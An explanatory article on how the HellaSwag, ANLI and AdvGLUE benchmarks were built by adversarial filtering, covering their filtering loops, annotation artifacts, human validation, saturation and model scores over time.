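# Adversarially filtered language benchmarks: HellaSwag, ANLI and AdvGLUE

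## What the three benchmarks test and why they were built

HellaSwag, Adversarial NLI (ANLI) and Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE) are English-language benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to score language models. They appeared between 2019 and 2021. Their builders produced candidate material, ran an existing model on it and kept what the model got wrong. This method is called adversarial filtering, and the model used to select the material is called the adversary model. Unlike an ordinary test set, which samples some kind of text, a filtered one is closer to a sample of one model's weaknesses. This affects how far anyone can trust its labels, rankings and scores.

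### One item from each

In HellaSwag the model reads the start of an everyday scene and picks the likeliest continuation from four. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, print an item that comes from a video caption. Two men are in a room. One takes out a bench stone, puts a little lubricant on it, picks up a knife and explains how to sharpen it. Then he

- "uses a sharpener to smooth out the stone using the knife";
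- shows how to cut "the bottom" with the knife and places a tube somewhere;
- "bends down and grabs the knife and remove the appliance";
- stops sharpening and cuts slivers of paper to show how sharp the knife is.

The last ending is right. All four mention the knife, so matching words against the context is not enough to identify it. A reader has to know that stones sharpen knives and not the reverse. BERT-Large, the larger version of a language model Google released in 2018, put all its probability on the first ending. People answer 95.6% of the items correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

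ANLI tests natural language inference (NLI). The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses a label: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it conflicts with it, neutral if it does neither. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, put this to their crowd workers as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the premise. In one item the premise defines a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The hypothesis reads "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The label is contradiction. The adversary model answered entailment, perhaps because half the hypothesis is true. One of the three people who checked the item called it neutral, and strictly the premise never says that a melee weapon is bad at range. A right answer depends on what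 a sensible reader would conclude, which is looser than logic. (Zellers and colleagues call HellaSwag's task "commonsense natural language inference", but it has no such labels.)

AdvGLUE alters items from an older benchmark. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film-review sentence about a primitive force that "seems to bubble up from the vast collective memory of the combatants". The model must classify the sentiment as positive or negative, and the correct answer is positive. An attack algorithm, a program that searches for damaging changes, turned "bubble" into "bybble", and the model's prediction changed to negative. This kind of change, which is meant to keep the correct answer the same, is called a perturbation. The altered item requires no more understanding than the original, but it tests whether one wrong letter changes the model's answer.

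The older benchmark, General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE; Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), combines nine existing English tasks, scores submissions through a website and averages the task scores into a single number. AdvGLUE covers five of the nine tasks. It leaves out some of the others because they have no well-defined attack or too little data.

| GLUE task | What the model decides | Training items in GLUE | Test items in AdvGLUE |
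|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a film-review sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | 1,420 |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 363,846 | 422 |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral, across ten text sources | 392,702 | 1,864 |
| QNLI | Does a Wikipedia sentence answer a given question? | 104,743 | 968 |
| RTE | Entailment or not, on news and Wikipedia text | 2,490 | 304 |

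### Training splits, fine-tuning and prompting

For benchmarks of this period, developers train a model on the training split, adjust its settings on a development (or validation) split, and report accuracy on a test split that the model should never have seen. The filtering covers different splits in each benchmark. HellaSwag's wrong endings are adversarial in both training and test items. ANLI's training split, with 162,865 items, includes many that the adversary model got right, and only the development and test splits, with 3,200 items each, consist entirely of confirmed errors. AdvGLUE has no training split, so developers train a model on ordinary GLUE data and then measure its accuracy on both unaltered items (clean accuracy) and adversarial ones (adversarial accuracy).

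The early scores on all three benchmarks come from fine-tuning, in which developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on the benchmark's own training split. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the user describes the task in the input, with a few worked examples ("few-shot") or none ("zero-shot"). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, says prompting has the advantage of giving a model less chance to learn the quirks of a narrow training set, but acknowledges that results were mostly still much worse than with fine-tuning.

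*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reports that Google's LaMDA-PT, prompted without examples (zero-shot), scored 57.0% on HellaSwag, while a fine-tuned BERT-Large scored 47.3%. On the first round of ANLI, the prompted model scored lower than a fine-tuned BERT, 39.6% against 57.4%, where guessing would score 33.3%. The models in each pair differ in size as well as method, so these results do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but they do show why a score should be reported with the method used. HellaSwag also has a subset called "zero-shot", which instead means that its items come from activity categories absent from the training split.

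### Answers without the premise

The GLUE paper describes NLI as "a task with no natural input distribution". Premises and hypotheses do not occur in pairs in ordinary text, so people have to write them. For SNLI and MultiNLI, the large NLI datasets of the time (MultiNLI is GLUE's MNLI), crowd workers saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one per label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) examined these hypotheses in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. In one premise, a woman sells bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis refers to "at least three people", the neutral one adds that she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money.

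Vague numbers, added purposes and negations recur across the data and correlate with the label. An unintended pattern that gives away the answer is called an annotation artifact. Some of these artifacts may have come from the instructions given to annotators. SNLI's sample premise had two dogs running through a field, and its sample answers contained "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". These phrases match patterns that Gururangan and colleagues later found in the data.

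A simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis, not the premise, got 67.0% of SNLI right and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets. Machine-written text can also give away the answer. On SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, BERT chose the right ending 74.8% of the time with the context removed.

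NLI models that were given the premise seemed to rely on the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into items that the premise-blind classifier got right and items that it got wrong. The strongest of three models they retested scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Keeping only the hard part amounts to adversarial filtering with a very weak adversary, and they recognized that this can create new clues. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a clue to the other two labels. Among other remedies, they suggested putting an adversarial system in the loop while people write the examples.

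### Benchmarks that wore out in a year

When GLUE was released in 2018, the best average score was 70.0. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported a score of 83.9 for the best model on May 24, 2019 and 87.1 for its human annotators. By early July a model had reached 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* by Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), who had already built SuperGLUE as a harder replacement. Scores rose faster on SWAG. When it came out, people scored 88% and the best models under 60%, but BERT soon passed 86%.

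There is some reason to doubt the human scores. Nangia and Bowman called their own estimate conservative, and their annotators were non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) also calls SuperGLUE's human baselines unreliable; for six of its tasks, crowd workers trained on 30 examples each. On a diagnostic set that experts wrote for GLUE, models scored 0.42 on a correlation scale, while people scored 0.80. Beating the human baseline on the main score was therefore weak evidence of human-like understanding.

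Nie and colleagues asked whether a benchmark could last longer and whether models were as good as their scores. To address both questions, they collected data in rounds, each against a stronger model, so that the benchmark would keep changing as models improved. Zellers and colleagues also wanted benchmarks to evolve with models. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, call 2019 the year of an "adversarial turn" and count HellaSwag as part of it.

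Wang, Xu and colleagues built AdvGLUE partly to give researchers a common test of robustness. By 2021 several groups had published training methods meant to make models robust, but some tested them on human-written adversarial sets and others on attack algorithms, so nobody could compare the results.

Filtering did not keep these benchmarks from becoming saturated, which happens when scores bunch so close to the ceiling that a benchmark no longer separates models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation on 60 benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE, HellaSwag and ANLI, by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best model by the statistical noise in that gap. They rated 29 of the 60 as highly saturated. The rate was 42.9% for benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% for those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant.

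Akhtar and colleagues' cut-off is generous because their formula replaces the number of items with its square root to stop very large test sets from dominating. A 10,000-item test therefore counts as 100 items and looks noisier than it is. Using the full number of items hardly changes the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18.3% of them stay in the same saturation band, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the headline count. Akhtar and colleagues think that continual adversarial collection may slow saturation, and they cite Dynabench, the platform that continued ANLI's rounds. Yet LiveBench, which its makers update regularly, scored 0.99 on an index with a maximum of 1.

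### What each method selects

The three sets apply the filter to different things.

| | HellaSwag | ANLI | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the filter selects | Distractors (wrong answer options); the right ending comes from the source text | Whole items: a new hypothesis for a given premise and label | Perturbations of existing GLUE items |
| Who or what produces candidates | OpenAI's GPT, a text generator from 2018 | Crowd workers, who see the model's prediction after each try | Attack algorithms, plus some older human-written sets |
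| Adversary model | BERT-Large | BERT-Large in round 1, groups of RoBERTa models (a stronger successor) in rounds 2 and 3 | BERT, RoBERTa and a RoBERTa ensemble |
| Who checks the result | Crowd workers, who weed out realistic wrong endings | Two other crowd workers, and a third if they disagree | Five crowd workers for most altered items, at least four of whom must agree on the original label |

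The human check matters for all three benchmarks because a model can give the correct answer and still be marked wrong if the item is mislabeled. Filtering for items that models fail therefore collects mislabeled items along with good ones.

### Three kinds of difficult input

People often call all three benchmarks tests of robustness, but the word covers several different problems. Text can be well formed and still hard, like the melee-weapon item. It can contain accidental errors, as when someone types in a hurry or writes in a second language. Or someone may have manipulated it to make a model fail. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) makes a similar distinction between deliberate perturbation and shifts that occur naturally, such as differences in grammar errors or dialect.

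The text in HellaSwag and ANLI is mostly well formed but hard. ANLI's writers tried to fool a model, but they used ordinary English and correct labels. HellaSwag contains errors (one caption includes "takes an knife", and many machine-written endings are barely grammatical), but nobody added them to mislead.

Only AdvGLUE contains much manipulated text, and its items vary widely. Of its 4,978 test items, 933 contain typos. Others have synonyms swapped in, syntax rearranged, or an irrelevant web address or the phrase "and true is true" added. Another 747 (15%) come from human-written datasets, including ANLI.

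AdvGLUE's typo items are a poor measure of how a model copes with careless users. The algorithm behind them, TextBugger, finds the words that matter most to the model's prediction and misspells those. AdvGLUE's builders then discarded every algorithmic attack that failed to fool all three of their adversary models. Users' typos fall on unimportant words as readily as on important ones, and most probably do no harm. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe their test as "approximately worst-case". In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) defend this focus on the worst case for adversarial collection generally, arguing that the worst case is what matters in critical systems.

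In computer vision, robustness to synthetic changes has brought little or no robustness to natural ones, and Wang, Wang and Yang found that whether the same is true for language is underexplored. AdvGLUE accuracy therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate on real users' typing. To measure that, a developer has to collect what users type, mistakes included, and score the model on it.

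## Selecting machine-written wrong answers: SWAG and HellaSwag

HellaSwag's filter comes from *SWAG*, an earlier benchmark with the same lead author. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) wanted a large multiple-choice test of everyday inference without the annotation artifacts that crowd workers leave when they write wrong answers, so they had a language model write the wrong answers instead. They generated far more than they needed and used simple classifiers to pick the ones that were hardest to tell from human writing.

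SWAG (Situations With Adversarial Generations) has about 113,000 questions, built from captions of successive moments in YouTube clips and films. A model sees one caption and the opening words of the next, and chooses among four endings. In one item, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, and the next caption begins with "She". The right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. In one wrong ending, she sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll. For test items, the right ending is always the real caption, so the builders knew it described something physically possible.

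### The filtering loop

Zellers and colleagues generated the wrong endings with an LSTM, an older type of neural network for processing sequences. They trained it on books and then on video captions, and used it to produce 1,023 different endings for each context. They trained five copies on different parts of the captions, so that each copy generated endings only for contexts whose real endings were not in its training data. They avoided beam search, a text-generation method that searches for highly probable wording, because its output would have been too predictable to pass for real captions.

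The loop then runs as follows:

1. Give each context nine of its 1,023 candidates as provisional distractors.
2. Split the contexts at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train the adversary model on the 80% to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. For each context in the other 20%, score the real ending and the distractors. A distractor is easy if it scores lower than the real ending.
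5. Swap two easy distractors for unused candidates that score higher than the ones they replace.
6. Return to step 2 with a fresh split and a newly trained adversary, and stop when its accuracy levels off.

This example shows one pass with invented numbers and, to keep it short, three distractors for the context instead of nine. A higher score means the adversary rates an ending as more likely to be real. It scores each ending separately, so the scores need not add up to 1.

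| Ending | Score | Lower than the real ending? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ending | 0.8 | | Always stays |
| Distractor A | 0.3 | Yes | Replaced |
| Distractor B | 0.9 | No | Stays |
| Distractor C | 0.5 | Yes | Replaced |

Adversarial filtering removes A and C because the adversary already scores them below the real ending, and keeps B because it scores higher than the real ending. Suppose the unused candidates score 0.85, 0.6 and 0.2. The 0.2 candidate can't help because it scores lower than both A and C. The 0.85 candidate can replace A and the 0.6 candidate can replace C, which leaves distractors at 0.85, 0.9 and 0.6.

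The new C is still easy, because 0.6 is below 0.8. The published algorithm allows this, since a replacement only has to beat the distractor it replaces. But the text of the same paper describes the replacements as endings that the model misclassifies, which would rule out 0.6. Anyone who reimplements the filter has to choose between the two rules. *DiscoSense* (Bhargava and Ng, 2022), a later benchmark built this way, describes another variant, which leaves an item alone if the adversary gets it wrong and otherwise replaces only its easiest distractor. Under that rule nothing in the example would change, because B already beats the real ending.

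On each pass, distractors can change only for the 20% of contexts held out from the adversary's training on that pass. If the adversary had trained on a context, it might recognize the real ending from memory, and its scores could not be used to tell which distractors are convincing.

### When a dataset counts as adversarial

Zellers and colleagues also define what the loop is trying to produce. Take a dataset D with N items, where xᵢ is the text of item i and yᵢ its label. Let f be a type of classifier with adjustable parameters θ, and let L be the loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. They measure

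I(D, f) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(f with parameters θᵢ\*, item i),

where θᵢ\* are the parameters that minimize the loss on all of D except item i.

The classifier f is trained on all items but one and tested on the held-out item. This is repeated for every item, and the losses are averaged. The dataset is adversarial for f if the expected average is high, though the definition sets no threshold for "high".

The held-out item comes from the same collection as the training items, so unfamiliar material cannot explain a failure, as it could in AdvGLUE. The definition is also specific to a particular f, so a dataset can be adversarial for one type of model and easy for another, and the definition doesn't cover future models.

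Applying the definition literally would mean training the classifier once for every item, more than 100,000 times. The builders instead use a random 80/20 split, which lets them update a fifth of the dataset after each training run.

For SWAG, f combined four small models to detect differences in style. The first used the lengths of the context and ending, plus perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The second averaged the meanings of the words and ignored their order. The third used short runs of words. The fourth processed the 100 most common words in sequence, with every rarer word reduced to its part of speech. Their joint accuracy fell from around 60% to close to chance, but it dropped substantially only after the other three models were added to the perplexity model.

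Crowd workers then checked the endings. Each worker saw the real ending with five that had survived the filter, chose the best and second best, and marked every ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish. They put the real ending in their top two 73.7% of the time. They also marked 33.3% of the machine-written endings as likely, so a wrong answer in SWAG is often plausible, but less likely than the right one. SWAG removed gibberish endings and any machine-written endings that workers ranked too high. After 1,000 examples, it considered agreement between workers good enough to use a single worker for each remaining context. The dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents per question.

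### Why BERT solved SWAG

SWAG came out in August 2018, and the best model in its paper, ESIM+ELMo, scored 59.2%. ESIM+ELMo was an NLI system that used word representations from a pretrained network. Two months later *BERT* (2018), by Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google, reported 86.3% for BERT-Large and 78.0% for OpenAI's GPT. The human score of 88% comes from the majority votes of five workers on only 100 questions, so its margin of error is about six points either way. An expert working alone scored 85%, so on this evidence BERT did about as well as people.

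In their HellaSwag paper, Zellers and colleagues found that BERT-Large needed only 64 SWAG training questions to pass ESIM+ELMo's score, but more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. They then retrained and retested BERT-Large on damaged versions of SWAG.

| What BERT-Large saw | Accuracy on SWAG's validation set |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Context, and endings with their words in random order | Less than 10 points lower |
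| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4% |

BERT lost only about 12 points when the context was removed, even though this left no situation to reason about. Shuffling the words, which destroys most of the sentence structure, also lowered its score surprisingly little. With neither context nor word order, BERT still did slightly better than ESIM+ELMo had done with the complete text. Zellers and colleagues called BERT a "rapid surface learner" and concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to recognize differences in style between human and machine writing.

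An independent test in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, by Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), supports them. BERT scored lower overall, 80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it, but in both experiments it kept about four-fifths of its lead over guessing without the context. Trichelair and colleagues also looked through the data and found repeated words and other signs of machine writing that the filter had missed.

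There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, the researchers trained BERT separately on each damaged version, so the scores show how much information the endings give away, but not that BERT ignores the context when it has one. Second, some endings are absurd in any context, such as SWAG's example of riding a horse using a hose, and rejecting them takes common sense. The shuffled endings are better evidence of style cues because a bag of words carries much less meaning than a sentence, though "horse" and "hose" are an odd pair in any order.

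The weakness was visible before BERT. In the original SWAG experiments, an ELMo-based model given only the endings scored about 43%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Zellers and colleagues warned at the time that subtle artifacts probably remained, because their adversary models relied only on style and mostly on the second sentence.

### How the generator limits the filter

Filtering again with a stronger adversary would not have fixed SWAG on its own. Zellers and colleagues tried this with BERT-Large as the adversary and SWAG's LSTM as the generator, and BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%. Filtering can only select from the endings the generator produces, and too few of the LSTM's endings could pass for human writing. When GPT wrote the endings instead, BERT's accuracy on video captions fell below 30%.

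HellaSwag therefore paired GPT with BERT-Large. It fine-tuned GPT on each source of text and sampled endings at random from GPT's predicted probabilities, because searching for the most likely wording would have overused common words. On each pass, it reset BERT-Large to its pretrained state and retrained it. This training sometimes failed and left BERT at about 25% accuracy, in which case HellaSwag skipped the swaps for that pass because a model at chance accuracy cannot identify easy distractors.

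HellaSwag also changed the source text. It keeps the captions from ActivityNet, the collection of YouTube clips, but replaces the film captions with passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles on subjects from making an origami owl to surviving a bank robbery. HellaSwag collected 80,000 WikiHow contexts of up to three sentences and tried endings of one, two and three sentences.

| Source | Generator | Length of ending | BERT-Large's accuracy after filtering |
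|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | SWAG's LSTM | Rest of a caption | About 75% |
| ActivityNet | GPT | Rest of a caption | Below 30% |
| WikiHow | GPT | One sentence | 35% |
| WikiHow | GPT | Two sentences | About 40% |
| WikiHow | GPT | Three sentences | About 50% |

(For one-sentence endings, a figure caption in the paper describes the final accuracy as random, which would be 25%.)

Longer endings give the generator more chances to make a mistake that BERT can detect. One-sentence endings are therefore the hardest for BERT, but short endings also make it hard for people to see that the wrong endings are wrong. On ActivityNet, where generated endings average 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), people got only 60% of the items right before human validation, while BERT scored 25.5%. On WikiHow, where the two-sentence endings average 41 tokens, people scored 93.5% and BERT 41.1%.

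Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences as a compromise, within what they call a "Goldilocks zone", where the generated text is nonsense to people but BERT often can't tell. They hypothesize that length explains the difference between the two sources, but the comparison can't confirm this because captions and how-to articles differ in much more than length. For example, a caption such as "the man then" leaves more reasonable continuations open than advice on a stated topic does.

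### Human validation and its price

At 60% accuracy, the ActivityNet items would have been useless as a test of common sense, so the builders revised them over several rounds of human checks. Each worker saw the context with six endings, the real one and five from the filter. After each round, the builders kept the three wrong endings that workers liked least and replaced the other two. They gave more weight to workers with a good record and dropped those who tended to prefer generated endings.

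For some contexts, workers disliked the real ending regardless of the alternatives. HellaSwag therefore kept only the contexts with the highest expected agreement, 25,000 from ActivityNet and 45,000 from WikiHow. Human accuracy on ActivityNet rose to 94%.

Validation, however, makes the questions easier for BERT as well as for people. The filter selects wrong endings that BERT classifies as real, and the workers remove those that also seem real to people. BERT-Large's accuracy on ActivityNet rose from 25.5% to 51.7% on the final test set, partly because of the validation and partly because the builders trained it for longer on the finished data.

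The human score therefore results from selection as well. HellaSwag selected distractors that BERT rated as plausible, then contexts on which people agreed with the real ending. Because the items were chosen to produce a gap, the difference between 47.3% and 95.6% would be smaller on an unselected sample of captions and how-to articles.

### The results in 2019

When HellaSwag came out in May 2019, its builders had tested every strong model available to them.

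| | All test items | Familiar activities | Activities absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo | 33.3% | 34.2% | 32.3% |
| BERT-Base | 40.5% | 42.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT | 41.7% | 44.0% | 39.3% |
| BERT-Large | 47.3% | 49.7% | 45.0% |
| People | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.7% |

BERT-Large came first among the models even though it had chosen the distractors. New activities cost it about five points and cost people nothing.

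Zellers and colleagues also trained BERT-Large on SWAG and tested it on HellaSwag. It scored 34.6%, 12 points lower than when it was trained on HellaSwag itself. On the WikiHow items, a kind of text SWAG does not contain, it scored 28%, hardly better than guessing. In the reverse test, a model trained on HellaSwag scored 15 points lower on SWAG than one trained on SWAG. Zellers and colleagues took this as a sign that solving SWAG had required hardly any general common sense.

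The 34.6% is weaker evidence for that than it looks. The filter had removed distractors that BERT-Large could recognize, so BERT-Large was likely to score low regardless of what it had learned from SWAG. The WikiHow items also differ from captions in subject, length and format. The experiments with missing context and shuffled words are more direct evidence for the same conclusion.

### Testing the case for evolving benchmarks

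Zellers and colleagues argue that a benchmark for a hard task can't stay fixed, because models will eventually solve any given dataset, perhaps by picking up its quirks. When models solve HellaSwag, as they did SWAG, the paper proposes to "crowdsource another dataset, with the same exact format, and see where models fail". The new version would use the best generator and the best adversary available at the time. The task itself would count as solved only when nobody could build a harder version.

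A model reached human accuracy on SWAG, a dataset of 113,000 questions, and a model could get most of that accuracy from the endings alone. HellaSwag then showed that a new version of the dataset could again be hard for every model its builders could get.

The HellaSwag paper also concludes that common-sense inference remained unsolved, but this does not follow as easily. BERT-Large scored low largely because the distractors had been selected to fool it. The other models' low scores are better evidence, because those models had no part in choosing the distractors, but all of them were already weaker than BERT-Large, so the experiment could not show how a stronger model would do.

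HellaSwag tried to estimate this by filtering WikiHow items with weaker adversaries. When BERT-Base did the filtering, BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters, scored 63%. The paper took this as a sign that a stronger model would not be enough to solve the task. But BERT-Large scored only about 40% when it did the filtering itself, so one step up in model size had recovered more than 20 points. The paper also extrapolated from a plot of accuracy against computing time, and estimated that without better algorithms or hardware, human-level accuracy would take a billion hours of pretraining on one graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years.

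The leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues kept for HellaSwag shows what happened instead.

| | Date | All test items | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | May 2019 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 85.2% | 74.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95.3% | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| People | | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

RoBERTa closed most of the gap in about two months. The forecast was not strictly wrong, because it allowed for better algorithms and RoBERTa was still ten points short of people, but it was no use for estimating how long the benchmark would last.

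The order of difficulty of the two sources also reversed. WikiHow was harder than the captions for BERT-Large but much easier for RoBERTa and GPT-4, as it had always been for people. This fits the HellaSwag paper's explanation, which is based on ending length. Two generated sentences contain more mistakes than half a caption, which helps a model that can detect them. The Goldilocks zone was specific to BERT and GPT in 2019, and it disappeared once a model could read the longer endings properly.

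Repeating the procedure with newer models gave a similar result. Bhargava and Ng built DiscoSense, in which a model chooses how a text continues after a connective such as "however" or "for example". They used CTRL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters that they trained to follow the connective, as the generator and RoBERTa-Large as the adversary. Over about 150 passes, the adversary's accuracy fell from between 86% and 90% to 34%. Most models of a similar design scored between 33% and 37%, and people scored 95.4%.

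ELECTRA-Large, however, which was already available when the benchmark came out, scored 65.9% on DiscoSense. It was trained to spot words that a machine had substituted in human text, and Bhargava and Ng suspect that this skill also helps it spot machine-written endings. Given only the endings, it scored 43.3%, against 32.7% for RoBERTa-Large. Filtering therefore protected the benchmark less well against ELECTRA than against RoBERTa's relatives, which were trained differently.

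In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) found the same problem with current models and human-written options. Ovcharov started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from examinations for Ukrainian judges, showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, in eight random orders, and discarded the items it got right five times or more. Without the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, which is below chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%.

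The filter partly worked. Of the twelve models in the main comparison that took no part in the filtering, ten scored at most 1.5 points above what their preference for certain answer positions would explain. The exceptions were the two most capable, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ovcharov tested whether memorizing the published questions explained the strong models' scores and found no evidence that it did. Unlike HellaSwag's procedure, this one drops whole items and leaves the distractors unchanged, but both use one model's failures to judge whether clues remain, and a stronger model can use clues that the first one missed. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, also found that stronger adversaries produce harder test sets, though the ranking of models depends on which adversary did the filtering.

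Rebuilding a benchmark for each generation of models therefore keeps it difficult only for a time, possibly a short one. Zellers and colleagues propose to call the task solved when nobody can build a harder version, but construction could also fail because generators had become too good, whether or not any model had common sense. As generators improve, more of their endings will make sense and so won't be wrong answers. Human validators would have to discard these, which could leave too few usable distractors. Something like this had begun on ActivityNet in 2019, where people could identify the real ending only 60% of the time before validation.

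Builders can avoid using a generator by taking distractors from human writing. Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues (2025) did this with HellaSwag's validation items in *PerCoR*. They replaced the machine-written endings with real endings from other items, chosen for similarity in meaning, and tuned the selection to lower GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. They made a harder version from the closest matches and an easier one that left out the three closest.

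| | Change in the two models' accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original HellaSwag | | 90% |
| Easier version | 5 to 7 points lower | 89.5% |
| Harder version | 14 to 16 points lower | 83% |

The models were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-27B. Alikhani and colleagues conclude that the style of the machine-written endings had helped both. This agrees with an audit by Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, which found that about 68% of models' answers on HellaSwag stayed the same without the context. The harder version is poor evidence for the role of style, because its distractors are also closer in meaning to the right answer, and people found it harder too. The easier version is better evidence, since the models did worse on it while people apparently did not. But people answered only 200 questions in each version, so a five-point fall in their accuracy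 could have gone undetected.

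## Asking people to write items a model gets wrong: ANLI

HellaSwag's filter could keep only what its text generator produced. ANLI replaces the generator with crowd workers, who see how the adversary model responds to each attempt and can change tactics. Nie and colleagues call this procedure HAMLET, short for "Human-And-Model-in-the-Loop Enabled Training". They ran it for three rounds, with a new adversary model in each.

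### One round, step by step

1. A worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk receives a short passage, which serves as the premise, and a target label.
2. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the label, worded so that the model might choose a different one.
3. The model classifies the hypothesis, and the worker sees the probability it gave to each label.
4. If the model chose the target label, the worker tries again with the same passage and label, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in rounds 2 and 3.
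5. If the model chose another label, the worker explains what might have misled it, and two other workers check the item. If they disagree, a third breaks the tie.

Workers earned a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed the check, and the pay rose in later rounds.

One round 1 item began with a Wikipedia passage about Kota Ramakrishna Karanth, an Indian lawyer and politician whose younger brother was a well-known novelist. The worker, whose target label was neutral, wrote that Karanth "has a brother who was a novelist and a politician", and BERT-Large answered entailment. The worker explained that the passage doesn't show whether the brother was also a politician. The word "politician" in the passage describes Karanth himself. Of the first two verifiers, one chose neutral and the other chose entailment, as the model had. A third chose neutral, so the item passed and is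 now in ANLI's development set.

Other attempts ended differently:

| Outcome | Where the item went |
|---|---|
| The model chose the target label | Training split only, with no check |
| The model chose another label, and two verifiers sided with the writer | Training, development or test split |
| The model chose another label, and two verifiers agreed on a label other than the writer's | Training split only |
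| The model chose another label, and the verifiers could not agree | Discarded |

Most attempts to write an item the model gets wrong fail, so most of the training split consists of items that the model got right and nobody checked. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a new model on the enlarged data and repeated the process.

### How the three rounds differ

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
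|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | One BERT-Large | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| Adversary's training data | SNLI and MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and round 1 | As in round 2, plus round 2 itself |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to articles, passages from RTE |
| Number of passages | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 |
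| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development and test items | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,200 each |

(FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence, here in a version converted to NLI.)

The RoBERTa models within a round differed only in their random training seed. The software picked one at random for each attempt so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. Round 3 added new kinds of text to test whether the models worked on text from outside Wikipedia.

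ANLI's passages are also much longer than SNLI's premises, which come from photo captions. Nearly all of ANLI's passages have more than 20 words, compared with 14% of SNLI's premises. Nie and colleagues expected longer passages to produce harder items, so some of ANLI's difficulty may come from length rather than from the adversarial writing.

Some workers wrote only for the test split. Earlier research had found that models can learn the habits of individual annotators, and a model that does so will score higher on those annotators' test items than on other people's. In Nie and colleagues' results, RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER scored 33.7% on the test-only workers' items and 32.8% on the whole test set, so those workers' items are no harder in themselves. After training on ANLI as well, it scored 49.7% and 53.7%, a gain of 16 points on the test-only workers' items and 21 on the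 whole set. Some of what models learn from ANLI's training split is therefore probably the style of its writers, although Nie and colleagues called the differences between the two sets of scores negligible.

### Errors before and after checking

Nie and colleagues report two error rates for each round, both as a share of the hypotheses collected. The unverified rate includes every hypothesis where the model disagreed with the writer's target label. The verified rate includes only those where other workers confirmed that label. The fourth column below is calculated from these two rates.

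| | Unverified error rate | Verified error rate | Share of apparent errors not confirmed | Mean tries (median) | Mean seconds per verified error (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 38% | 3.4 (2) | 199 (125) |
| Round 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 51% | 6.4 (4) | 355 (189) |
| Round 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 51% | 6.4 (4) | 284 (157) |
| Round 3, Wikipedia only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 53% | 7.4 (5) | 337 (190) |

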